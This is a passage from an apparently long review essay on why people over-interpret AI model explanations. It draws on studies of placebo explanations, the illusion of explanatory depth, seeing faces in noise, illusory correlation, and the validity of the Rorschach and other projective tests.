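### Shuffled explanations and language-model judges

A bland placebo differs from a real explanation in style as well as content. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, avoided the difference in style by shuffling real explanations, so that each was paired with a case it did not describe. However, their judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment is not evidence about people.

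The explanations were about a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. The same two language models had written them from SHAP scores. For each of 60 weeks, the judges saw the forecast, the data behind it and the SHAP scores, and estimated which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Text shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
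|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Real explanation | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| Shuffled explanation | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The real explanations led to only five more correct answers than the shuffled ones, out of 240 judgements each. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The increase was significant for real explanations (p = 0.002) but only borderline for shuffled ones (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12). Taken at face value, the real explanations raised confidence by only 0.14 of a point, and the shuffled ones by about two-thirds as much.

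The task also helps explain the similar accuracy. SHAP scores show what pushed a forecast up or down, not whether the forecast was right, and the judges could already see the scores, so a real explanation had little to add on this question. A better test would use human readers and, like the chess and pension studies, a question that a correct explanation should make easier to answer.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

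People often think they understand something until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Participants rated their understanding of devices such as crossbows, or of natural phenomena such as tides, then explained how these work or answered questions about them. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower. The effect is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, procedures or the plots of films.

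Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarize four proposed causes:

- People who have just looked at something overestimate how much of it they will remember.
- People who can name the parts of a system feel that they know how the parts work together.
- It is hard to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, whereas the capital of a country is either right or wrong.
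- Most people rarely have to explain complicated things, so they seldom discover what they don't know.

The second cause applies especially well to attributions. A reader who sees that credit history raises a loan's predicted risk and that income lowers it may feel they know how the model works, without knowing how it combines the two.

Chromik and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with SHAP scores shown as red and blue shading, and could try out requests of their own. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, predicted its behaviour in eight questions and saw the correct answers. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people took part with a moderator, and 107 took part alone online. Only the online group began by studying the model's predictions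 without explanations.

| Mean rating of own understanding | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Ratings fell significantly in both groups between exploring the explanations and seeing the correct answers. The moderated group's ratings dropped as soon as people had to write down what they knew, as in the original experiments. The online group spent less than half as long exploring the explanations, and its ratings hardly changed until people saw their results.

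That last drop is weaker evidence of an illusion. People in the online group got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, and almost anyone would lower their rating after learning their score was that low. The drop in the moderated group after writing is stronger evidence, because nobody had yet told them that they were wrong.

The table also shows that most of the feeling of understanding came before the explanations. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 after a few minutes with the bare predictions, and the explanations added only 0.42. Nobody took the test before seeing explanations, so this increase might have been partly justified by a real gain in understanding. The experiment shows that people overrated their understanding of a model they had studied with attributions, but it doesn't show that the attributions caused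 most of the error.

Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and some of their remarks show how false beliefs formed. When a case surprised them, they looked for a short rule to remember it by. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, overlooking the effect of another feature such as gender. Everyone noticed that features interacted, but they often overestimated or underestimated how much the interactions mattered.

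### What readers infer from missing information

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues directly tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of models that predicted the risk of chronic diseases. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so errors in the explanations could not account for any misreading.

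Each person saw four kinds of explanation. A bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall. A map showed how the prediction for one patient would change with two of the features. A counterfactual gave, in one sentence, a glucose level and a BMI at which the model would have put the patient at low risk instead. The fourth explanation was the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

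For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, the bar chart shows how much a feature matters but not in which direction, so it is impossible to infer from the chart whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct on stated information | Correct on unstated information |
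|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures were calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. All but one of the scores on unstated information are below the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers. People who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were also more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't tell.

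Xuan and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that explanations that are easy to understand are also easier to over-interpret. People understood the bar chart and the map better than the counterfactual and over-interpreted them more. But they found the model itself about as hard to understand as the counterfactual, and over-interpreted it nearly as much as the two easy explanations.

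Response bias may explain some of the errors. "Impossible to infer" was always right for unstated information and always wrong for stated information. A person who was reluctant to choose it, perhaps because it felt like giving up, would do badly on unstated information and well on stated information, whatever they had understood. The confidence result has a similar weakness, since people who feel unsure are more likely to say they can't tell. General knowledge could also have misled people, because a higher BMI does raise the risk of diabetes. That would still be over-interpretation, since participants would be attributing to the model something they knew about the disease.

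### Whether expertise protects readers

There is little evidence that technical training prevents these mistakes. Chromik and colleagues cite *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, which observed data scientists and machine-learning engineers using interpretability tools. The participants took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. Chromik and colleagues also mention a fraud-detection case study in which users did not question the explanations even when the researchers prompted them to.

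In *The Who in XAI*, Upol Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in explanations that consisted of numbers, though for different reasons. Everyone in Eiband's study of the diet app had a background in IT, and most still said they trusted the algorithm after reading the placebo.

This evidence doesn't show that experts are misled as easily as other people. Overlooking a problem is different from drawing a false conclusion from a chart, and Eiband and colleagues had no lay participants for comparison. Knowledge of the subject may also help more than knowledge of AI. A strong chess player would see that "This move is the most advantageous" adds nothing. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that task experts' ratings of explanations are more informative than other people's, and they limit their own conclusions to people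 without such expertise.

### Satisfaction and trust as aims in themselves

One could object that these studies hold explanations to the wrong standard. Most people who use a diet app want reassurance that it has taken their circumstances into account, rather than a way to predict its behaviour, and a short, friendly reason may be all they need. Shymanski and colleagues accept this for some cases, such as a patient who wants to know that a prescription is for their condition but probably not how the drug works. Eiband and colleagues suggest that an app could show a placebo explanation until it has enough information about a new user to give a real one. People may also not read an explanation they find unpleasant, even if it is informative.

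Satisfaction is a reasonable aim, but a developer who adopts it still needs a placebo control. If an empty sentence satisfies people as well as an attribution does, the attribution is unnecessary, and the satisfaction scores aren't evidence that people understand the model. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* observes that many papers on explanations don't clearly say what task the explanation should help with, and that others assess only whether people understand it or find it intuitive.

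Trust is harder to defend as an aim in itself, because its value depends on whether the system is trustworthy. Eiband and colleagues quote researcher Adrian Weller's warning that a company might offer an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users". A rejected loan applicant given such an explanation may feel fairly treated and still not know what to change before applying again. In the pension study, people who read placebo explanations were as satisfied with the assistant as people who read useful ones, but they chose filing ages about half a year further from the best ones.

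## Laboratory research on seeing patterns in noise

It is hard to prove that someone has read too much into a feature visualization, because the image usually contains some information about the unit. Psychologists have studied a simpler case, where people look for faces or letters in pure visual noise. The noise contains neither, so any face or letter they report is an error.

### Expecting to see something

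Signal detection theory treats seeing a face as a decision. Any image, including random noise, gives a viewer a stronger or weaker impression of a face, and the viewer reports a face when the impression passes a threshold. Someone who expects many faces lowers the threshold, which increases both hits and false alarms without improving sensitivity.

Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested how expectations affected what 74 people reported seeing. Participants watched dots that moved like the joints of a walking person, or the same dots scrambled, among other moving dots that served as noise. Half of the clips showed a walker, but the researchers told one group that 75% would and the other that 25% would. People who expected more walkers were more willing to say they saw one. Their response bias (c) was lower than the other group's by 0.27 with the least noise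 and by 0.53 with the most. For a viewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, a shift of 0.53 centred on neutral would raise hits from 59% to 78% and false alarms from 22% to 41%.

The paper shows that the threshold moved, but it does not compare the two groups' sensitivity, so it can't establish that discrimination stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have relied on the stated percentage when they couldn't see much. In both groups, more noise made people more inclined to answer "no", which contradicts the idea that people automatically see living things whenever the evidence is poor. Expectation had no significant effect on the 26 people who guessed the study's purpose before the halfway point.

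### Faces and letters in pure noise

In *Seeing Jesus in Toast* (2014), Liu, Li and colleagues trained volunteers on images in which a face or letter became harder and harder to make out. They then showed the volunteers only noise, but told them that half of the images contained a face or letter. The volunteers reported faces in 34% of the noise images and letters in 38%.

*Faces in the mist* (Rieth, Lee and colleagues, 2011) used the same kind of task with 699 students, who never learned whether their answers were right. The researchers used the same 480 noise images to test for faces and for letters. In a third experiment, they drew an oval on every image to show where a face might be. The table shows the percentage of noise images in which students reported a target.

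| Stage | Faces | Letters | Faces, with oval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with easy targets | 5% | 7% | 3% |
| Training with harder targets | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Training with noise only | 29% | 32% | 31% |
| Main test, noise only | 39% | 38% | 41% |

These figures leave out students who missed most of the easy targets or reported fewer than five targets in the main test. With everyone included, the rates in the main test were 32%, 36% and 36%.

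The students rarely reported faces that weren't there while half of the images contained real ones, but their rate of false reports rose steeply, from 6% to 39%, once the real faces stopped. If the impressions that noise produces follow a normal curve, their threshold for reporting a face fell from about 1.55 standard deviations above the average impression to about 0.28. They apparently kept looking for roughly as many faces as they had been led to expect, and accepted weaker and weaker evidence to find them.

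Some of them may just have been following instructions, since the researchers had asked them to report a target about half the time, though in interviews afterwards the vast majority said they were convinced that some of the images had contained targets. Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory face detection in pure noise images* (a different Zimmermann from the one who tested feature visualizations), found reason to doubt such reports. They ran a version of the task with nine people in a brain scanner, who reported faces in 23.5% of the noise images on average. Earlier studies had found that brain areas specialized for faces became more active when people reported one, but this happened in four of the nine. The researchers later managed to question three of the other five, and two said they had seen no faces and had pressed the button because they thought the researchers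 expected it.

Some false reports may therefore come from people saying what the researcher wants to hear, but probably not all of them do. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* describes a version of the face task designed to reduce yes-saying, along with several other experiments. The results support the view that people with more vivid mental imagery or less confidence in what they see are more prone to pareidolia.

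### Recovering the shape from the noise

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) found a way to reconstruct what people were looking for. They showed a few observers unstructured noise over many sessions. The observers looked for the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. The researchers report that the observers "firmly believed" they saw the letter and the smile.

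The reconstruction takes four steps:

1. Record whether the observer accepted or rejected each noise image.
2. Sort the images into an accepted pile and a rejected pile.
3. At every pixel position, calculate the average brightness in each pile.
4. Subtract one average from the other and display the result as a picture.

For a pixel p, the result is

C(p) = average brightness of p in accepted images − average brightness of p in rejected images

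This picture, called a classification image, resembled an S when the observer had been looking for an S.

To see why, suppose that each pixel is black or white at random, and that the observer is looking for a black S. A pixel on the path of the S is black in 50% of all the images. The observer is slightly more likely to accept images that happen to have more black pixels along that path, so the pixel might be black in 52% of the accepted images. Nobody could notice this in a single image, but every pixel on the path has the same small excess, and pixels elsewhere have none. With 5,000 accepted images, the standard error for each pixel is about 0.7 percentage points, so the S shows up in the average of the accepted images. With 240, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the noise hides the S. This is why Zimmermann and colleagues, who used 480 images per person, saw no facial features in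 their averages. They mention an experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns that used 10,500. The psychology blog cogsci.nl shows the "ghost faces" from that experiment, one for each of five participants.

The average of all the noise images is a featureless grey, so any S in the accepted pile must come from the way the observer sorted the images. The recovered shape therefore describes the observer rather than the stimulus. Still, the individual choices were not arbitrary, because the observer picked images that were slightly more S-like than the rest. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* makes the more general point that reports of signals in noise can reflect chance patterns in the stimulus rather than complete hallucinations.

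The method doesn't always produce a recognizable picture. When Rieth and colleagues averaged the responses of whole groups, letter reports depended on dark patches near the centre, but face reports depended on patches scattered across the image. The researchers suggest that students saw faces in different places, so averaging blurred them together. When an oval marked where to look, a rough pattern of eyes, nose and mouth emerged.

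### What makes an image easy to misread

People don't see faces in every random texture. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, collected 5,000 photographs of objects that look like faces, and proposed two mathematical models of when such accidents happen. One of them treats a face as four regions, which must contain a left eye, a right eye, a nose and a mouth. Random features of each kind fall into each region at an average rate λ. A region looks right if it contains exactly one feature of the correct kind, which has probability λe^(−λ), and none of the other three kinds, which has probability e^(−3λ). The probability that all four regions look right is therefore

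P = (λe^(−λ) × e^(−3λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

This probability is highest, at about 1 in 14,000, when λ is 1/4, so that each region contains one feature of any kind on average. It falls to about 1 in 360,000 if λ is 0.05, because features are usually missing, and to about 1 in 9 million if λ is 1, because unwanted features spoil the face. The other model treats an image as a sum of wave patterns instead of features, and also predicts a peak at medium complexity.

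Hamilton and colleagues tested the prediction by asking 14 people to count the faces in noise images, which ranged from a few soft blobs to fine grain. People reported the most faces at a medium level of detail, and this level was the same or nearly the same for everyone. Face-detection software showed a similar peak. Because the researchers told participants there were no correct answers and asked them to count anything that felt like a face, the experiment measured impressions rather than false beliefs.

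Symmetry may also help people see faces in noise. In *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, eight observers found more than 1,000 faces in noise with mirror symmetry. They used menus to describe each face's species, age, gender and expression, and could answer that a trait was not visible.

These results may matter for feature visualization, because regularization that favours broad shapes over static may make the images more like those in which pareidolia is common. However, Hamilton and colleagues did not test such images, and the unit may still respond to a shape that regularization makes visible.

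### Does lacking control make people see patterns?

In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008), Whitson and Galinsky reported six experiments in which participants who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise, perceive false correlations in stock market information and believe in conspiracies. In some of the experiments, they made participants feel powerless by asking them to recall an incident that they could not control. If the effect is real, it might also apply to engineers struggling to understand an opaque model.

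Later experiments cast doubt on this finding. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the detection of living agents. They found no overall effect of manipulating control, and their Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an effect. They also reanalysed the earlier literature and found strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results.

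This does not completely refute the original claim. Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, note that most attempts at replication changed either the method of inducing the feeling or the outcome measured. They also analyzed what people wrote when asked to recall having or lacking control. The two kinds of memories differed in how emotional they were and what area of life they concerned, so any effect might come from something other than control. In an earlier pair of experiments, *Lacking Control* (2011), people who lacked control saw more illusory patterns if the situation was negative but fewer if it was positive, which fits this possibility. The evidence is too weak to support any claim that feeling powerless makes people over-interpret AI models.

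### How far the comparison with model explanations goes

In the position paper *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue that people's readiness to see false patterns, their habit of attributing human qualities to machines, and commercial pressure lead AI researchers to see signs of general intelligence that aren't there. Their argument draws on psychological research into superstition, randomness and confirmation bias. It gives reasons to expect over-interpretation, but they did no experiments on people and did not measure how common it is.

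The comparison works best for ambiguous displays such as feature visualizations. An engineer looking at one usually assumes it shows something recognizable, much as Rieth's students assumed that half of the images contained a face. Engineers also get little feedback, so one who sees a snout and mistakenly names the unit a dog detector won't find out unless someone tests the name on new photographs. Two engineers with different expectations might also see different things in the same image, as the students did when they looked for faces or letters in the same noise. Feedback doesn't always prevent mistakes, though. Baer's participants learned the right answer after each practice curve, and many still described a false rule.

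Unlike pure noise, most explanations contain some signal. Even a single synthetic image helped Borowski's participants choose the right photograph about 65% of the time. Lowering the threshold for reporting a pattern can only add errors in pure noise, but with a real explanation it can also help people notice something true. The false-report rates of 30% to 40% therefore can't be used to estimate how often people misread heatmaps.

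Altmeyer and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on a language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements by the US central bank. A probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity, could predict inflation to some extent. But the probe also gave higher predictions for made-up sentences about growing numbers of birds and lower ones for sentences about shrinking numbers, although the effect was weaker than for sentences about prices. The pattern in the model's activity was real, but interpreting it as economic understanding would have been a mistake.

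Interpreting an explanation is also slower than seeing a face. Rieth's images stayed on the screen for at most 600 milliseconds, while someone can spend minutes on a reasoning trace and then discuss it with a colleague. The extra time lets people correct a first impression, but also build a more elaborate story around it. Levy's participants did no better when they spent longer on a question. Psychologists disagree about how automatic pareidolia is. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* describes two competing theories. In the first, people actively interpret ambiguous images as faces. In the second, a fast detection system makes an error. Pareidolia is more similar to interpreting an explanation if the first theory is right.

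A 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, which Altmeyer and colleagues also cite, may be a better parallel for reasoning traces. People who watched a short film of moving geometric shapes described it as a story about human-like characters, so they were attributing motives to the shapes as well as recognizing them.

Finally, people can see a face in a cloud without believing that one is there. *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson's disease* describes a clinical test for pareidolia that accounts for this. When patients say that a noise image "looks like a face", the examiner asks whether there is actually a face in it or just something that resembles one, and counts the response as pareidolia only if they say there is actually a face. Studies of explanations need a similar follow-up question, because a person who says that a feature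 visualization looks like a dog may not be claiming that the unit detects dogs.

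## What research on projective tests found about expert readers

In a Rorschach test, a psychologist shows a patient ten inkblots, asks what each one looks like, and uses the answers to assess the patient's personality. The errors that matter here are those the psychologist makes in deciding what the answers reveal about the patient. Patients who report bats and faces are experiencing pareidolia, but nobody thinks the bats are really there. Psychologists are a closer parallel to AI researchers than volunteers looking at noise, because they are trained experts who can take their time and the material they interpret may contain real information.

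### Three tests and their interpretation

A projective test infers traits from responses to ambiguous material. The idea is that people draw on their own needs and experiences when they make sense of something unclear. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000), in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, reviewed the evidence on three widely used tests:

- The Rorschach Inkblot Test dates from the 1920s. Psychologists can score the answers on more than 100 characteristics, such as whether the patient described the whole blot or only part of it.
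- In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), people make up stories about pictures of ambiguous scenes. One picture shows a young woman grabbing the shoulders of a young man who seems to be pulling away.
- In the Draw-a-Person test, people draw a person on a blank sheet of paper, then another of the opposite sex.

Clinicians have drawn specific conclusions from the results. Scientific American's *What's Wrong with This Picture?*, a popular article based on the same review, gives several examples. Some psychologists take attention to stray splotches in an inkblot as a sign of obsessiveness, and answers based on the white spaces as a sign of contrariness. In drawings, they may link large eyes to paranoia and long neckties to sexual aggression. In a 1995 survey that Lilienfeld and colleagues cite, 82% of clinical psychologists said they used the Rorschach inkblot test at least occasionally.

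### Students who rediscovered the clinicians' signs

By the 1960s, many studies had failed to confirm the signs that clinicians saw in drawings, yet clinicians still relied on them. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes a 1967 study in which the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman looked for the reason. The Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which characteristics. Of those who replied, 91% linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness and 82% linked a large or emphasized head to intelligence.

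The Chapmans then showed students a series of drawings, each with two statements about the man who had supposedly drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans had assigned the statements at random, so no feature of the drawings went with any symptom. The students still reported the same signs as the clinicians, including unusual eyes for suspiciousness and broad shoulders for concern with manliness.

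This is an illusory correlation, in which people see a relation between two things that the data do not contain. The Chapmans also used the term for cases where people overestimate a real relation or get its direction wrong. The students had no training in the test, so their signs most likely came from everyday associations, such as the one between watchful eyes and suspicion. In *Test results are what you think they are*, Chapman and Chapman (1982) suggest that clinicians do the same, projecting their own preconceptions into their descriptions of patients.

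King and Koehler (2000) report in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* that the effect was just as strong when students went through the drawings on three consecutive days, or looked at each one for as long as they liked. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) report in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that it persisted even when the true correlation was negative, so that a sign appeared less often with its supposed symptom than without it. They attribute the effect to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind.

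In 1969, the Chapmans published a similar study of the Rorschach test, looking at signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classified as a mental disorder. Most clinicians named answers with an obvious verbal connection to homosexuality, such as feminine clothing or genitals, although research had not supported these signs. Few named the less obvious answers that had some statistical support. Students who saw answers randomly paired with descriptions again reported the signs the clinicians had named. *Judgment under Uncertainty* notes that illusory correlations also kept people from detecting real ones.

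Training may not protect against this. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham, who used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true-or-false questionnaire with scales such as "Depression". They paired scale names with descriptions of behaviour so that no description appeared more often with one scale than another. Undergraduates still reported a link for 6 of the 10 descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI reported one for 9.

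### Counting only the cases that fit

Watts and colleagues explain illusory correlation partly as a failure to consider all four combinations of two events. Take an invented set of 100 patients:

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Drew unusual eyes | 24 | 36 |
| Drew ordinary eyes | 16 | 24 |

Suspicious patients make up 40% of each row, so drawing unusual eyes is unrelated to suspicion in these data. But a clinician who has seen these patients can remember 24 who fit the theory, and the 36 who drew unusual eyes but weren't suspicious are less memorable.

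A researcher who names a unit after the photographs that activate it most strongly has only one row of such a table. If most of those photographs show dogs, the unit looks like a dog detector, but the researcher doesn't know how many other photographs of dogs leave it inactive. The researcher can fill in the missing row by running the network on more photographs, including many of dogs, and counting how many with and without dogs leave the unit inactive.

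### Strong evidence against a plausible idea

King and Koehler measured how far associations between words can outweigh data in graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. They took six claims from two handbooks, including that large handwriting indicates egotism. They collected 40 handwritten copies of the same recipe and randomly paired each with an invented personality profile. In the first experiment, 78 students studied these pairs for 15 minutes, then rated how strongly each handwriting feature went with each trait.

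On average, the students' ratings agreed with the graphologists on all six claims. Some of the students had seen profiles with every score reversed, which should have led them to opposite conclusions if they followed the data. Instead, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.83. A separate group of students, who knew nothing about the experiment, had judged how similar in meaning pairs of words such as "fast" and "impulsive" were. Their judgements accounted for 47% of the variation in the ratings.

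The students may have seen no pattern but felt they had to report something. To test this, King and Koehler gave 58 other students profiles with four nearly perfect correlations (0.95 or higher). For each student, two of these agreed with the graphologists' claims and two contradicted them. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −4 to 4, where a positive number means the average rating matched the data.

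| Handwriting feature and trait | Data agreed with graphologists | Data contradicted graphologists |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and impulsiveness | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Size and egotism | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Spacing and extraversion | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Slope and optimism | 1.0 | 0.0 |

King and Koehler write that students could generally identify the true direction of these relations. That is generous, because when the data contradicted graphology, only the ratings for size were clearly in the right direction. Students reported that fast writers were impulsive after seeing 40 cases in which fast writers were almost always cautious. Speed was one of the harder features to judge, which may have made it easier for students to see what they expected.

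Relying on prior beliefs may be reasonable for someone who only vaguely remembers 40 cases. But the students had instructions to judge from these cases alone, and people who fill gaps in the evidence with their expectations cannot then use that evidence to check those expectations.

The participants were also students rather than graphologists. Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues tested trained clinicians in *Seek and Ye Shall Find* (1996). They gave the clinicians a set of test results that included the Rorschach, the TAT and a drawing test. They suggested to half of the clinicians that the person had borderline personality disorder, and to the other half that the person had paranoid personality disorder. The clinicians rated a diagnosis higher when it had been suggested to them. They may have reasonably treated the suggestion as extra information about the patient, but in that case their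 ratings were not an independent reading of the tests.

### Four standards for a test

Psychologists have developed standards for deciding whether a test deserves trust, and each one suggests a question about methods for interpreting AI models.

| Standard | For a psychological test | For an interpretability method |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do different scorers, or repeated tests, give the same result? | Do different researchers, or repeated runs, give a unit the same description? |
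| Criterion validity | Does the score go with something outside the test, such as a diagnosis or later behaviour? | Does the description predict what the model does with new inputs? |
| Norms | What do ordinary people score? | What does the method report for ordinary units and models? |
| Incremental validity | Does the test improve predictions based on information already available? | Does the explanation improve predictions based on the model's inputs and outputs? |

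#### Reliability

Graphology shows that readers can agree with one another without being right. King and Koehler cite a review by Geoffrey Dean, who found that different graphologists' interpretations of the same handwriting had an average correlation of 0.42. Among untrained people, the correlation was 0.30. But handwriting's correlation with personality was only about 0.12, and Dean thought that weak studies might have inflated even this figure. The readers agreed because they associated the same handwriting features with the same traits.

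Low agreement is still a problem, because it limits how accurate a test can be. If r is the correlation between a test score and anything else, then

|r| ≤ √reliability

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Exner tried to make the Rorschach more rigorous with the Comprehensive System, a set of detailed rules for giving and scoring the test. Exner claimed a reliability of at least 0.85 for every score. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe a later study in which two trained scorers reached that level for only about half of roughly 95 scores. The reliability of the Schizophrenia Index was 0.45 in one group of people and 0.56 in another. With a reliability of 0.45, the index's correlation with a diagnosis could not exceed 0.67.

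The Schizophrenia Index is one of the Rorschach scores with some validity. By contrast, when Lilienfeld and two colleagues used TAT stories to measure how far ahead people think, their scorers agreed perfectly, but the scores had almost no relation to other measures of the same trait. A detailed scoring manual can make scorers agree perfectly even when the score is meaningless.

#### Norms

A clinician needs to know how healthy people score before treating a score as a sign of illness. The Comprehensive System included norms for this purpose. *Effective Use of Projective Techniques in Clinical Practice* (Garb, Wood and colleagues, 2002) describes a study in which 123 adults took the Rorschach. None had ever been in a psychiatric hospital, and none had received psychological treatment for at least two years. Their average score for distorted perception was 0.21, compared with 0.07 in the norms,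 a difference of more than two standard deviations. About one in six scored in the disturbed range on the Schizophrenia Index.

Another study tested 100 children whose behaviour was healthier than average. It reported that, judged by the norms, "Their distortion of reality and faulty reasoning approach psychosis."

The norms contained errors. Of the 700 adult records behind them, 221 were duplicates. The norms for how well people's answers fitted the shapes of the blots also appear to have used the wrong scoring rules since 1983, which could explain some of the largest discrepancies.

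Gregory Meyer, a defender of the Rorschach, replied with data from 2,125 people in nine international studies. Across 69 scores, they looked only about 0.4 standard deviations more disturbed than the norms. The critics calculated a figure of about 0.8 from 14 scores in the same data. But they had chosen those scores partly for their large discrepancies in the study of 123 adults, so Meyer's figure is probably a better guide to the typical error. Even an error of 0.4 would raise the share of healthy people classed as abnormal from 2.3% to 5.5%, if scores follow a normal curve and clinicians set the cutoff at two standard deviations above average.

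Garb and colleagues also describe a psychologist whose licence a state board had suspended after a period of alcohol abuse. When the suspension ended, the psychologist took several tests. The MMPI results were "essentially normal", but the Rorschach results suggested severe disturbance, and the board refused to return the licence. One Rorschach score was 4, more than two standard deviations below Exner's average but only 0.6 below that of the 123 adults. Garb prepared a statement for the psychologist's lawyer on the problems with the Rorschach, and the board soon settled.

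An AI researcher could make the same mistake by finding a feature that seems related to deception in a model suspected of dishonesty and taking it as confirmation. The finding means little unless the researcher also knows how often the same search finds such a feature in models that nobody suspects.

#### Criterion validity

Lilienfeld and colleagues did not conclude that projective tests are worthless. They asked whether each score had a consistent relation to a specific symptom, behaviour or trait, in several rigorous studies by independent teams. A few scores met this standard or came close:

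- Bizarre wording, and answers that did not fit the shape of the blot, were related to schizophrenia and perhaps to bipolar disorder.
- Some Rorschach scales from outside the Comprehensive System predicted how patients would respond to treatment or how dependent they were on others.
- A TAT scoring scheme for how people think about relationships distinguished patients with borderline personality disorder from other people.
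- TAT scores for achievement motivation had an average correlation of 0.22 with outcomes such as income, against 0.13 for questionnaires.

Most Rorschach scores did not meet the standard. Independent researchers usually found no relationship between the test's Depression Index and diagnoses of depression, and proposed signs of psychopathy also failed to replicate. The Scientific American article reports no strong evidence that any specific sign in a drawing is linked to a trait. People who draw badly have somewhat higher rates of psychological disorders, but clinicians tend to see mental illness in healthy people who can't draw. Combining many features into one overall impression worked better in a few studies, possibly because the errors in individual signs cancel out.

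The successful Rorschach scores may have worked because they sample a symptom directly, while the failed drawing signs only symbolize a trait. A patient who gives incoherent answers about an inkblot is displaying the disordered speech that psychiatrists use to diagnose schizophrenia, whereas large eyes in a drawing are only a symbol of suspicion. A similar distinction may apply to AI. When researchers cover the snow in a photograph and the network stops answering "wolf", they have observed the behaviour they want to explain, but they are relying on a symbol if they call a unit a "danger detector" because its feature visualization looks menacing.

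Even a valid test can be of little use for finding something rare. Suppose a test flags 80% of people with a condition and 20% of people without it. In a study where half the participants have the condition, 80% of those flagged will have it. In a clinic where one person in twenty has the condition, 50 of every 1,000 people will have it. The test will flag 40 of them, along with 190 people who don't have it, so only 17% of those flagged will have the condition. The same arithmetic applies to any tool for detecting rare behaviour in an AI model.

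#### Incremental validity

The Rorschach takes two to three hours to give, score and interpret, so it needs to add something to what the clinician already knows. Garb and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which psychologists and advanced graduate students tried to distinguish between groups of patients, such as people with bipolar disorder and people with schizophrenia. They were right 58% of the time with the Rorschach alone, 76% with the MMPI alone and 74% with both.

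In a 1975 study cited by Lilienfeld and colleagues, clinical psychologists tried to tell psychiatric patients from nurses. They were right 88% of the time with the MMPI alone, but only 80% after they also saw TAT stories. Perhaps they gave the vivid stories too much weight. In Shen and Huang's study, saliency maps made people worse at guessing a network's errors, possibly for a similar reason.

A statistical formula can avoid this problem by giving each piece of information a fixed weight. With formulas, a few Rorschach scores did add useful information. For example, adding a measure of disordered thinking to an interview improved predictions of future psychotic symptoms. Adding the Depression Index to the MMPI raised the correlation with diagnoses of depression from 0.33 to 0.35, which increased the variation explained from about 11% to 12%. Independent teams had replicated few of these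 results by 2000.

### The defence of the Rorschach

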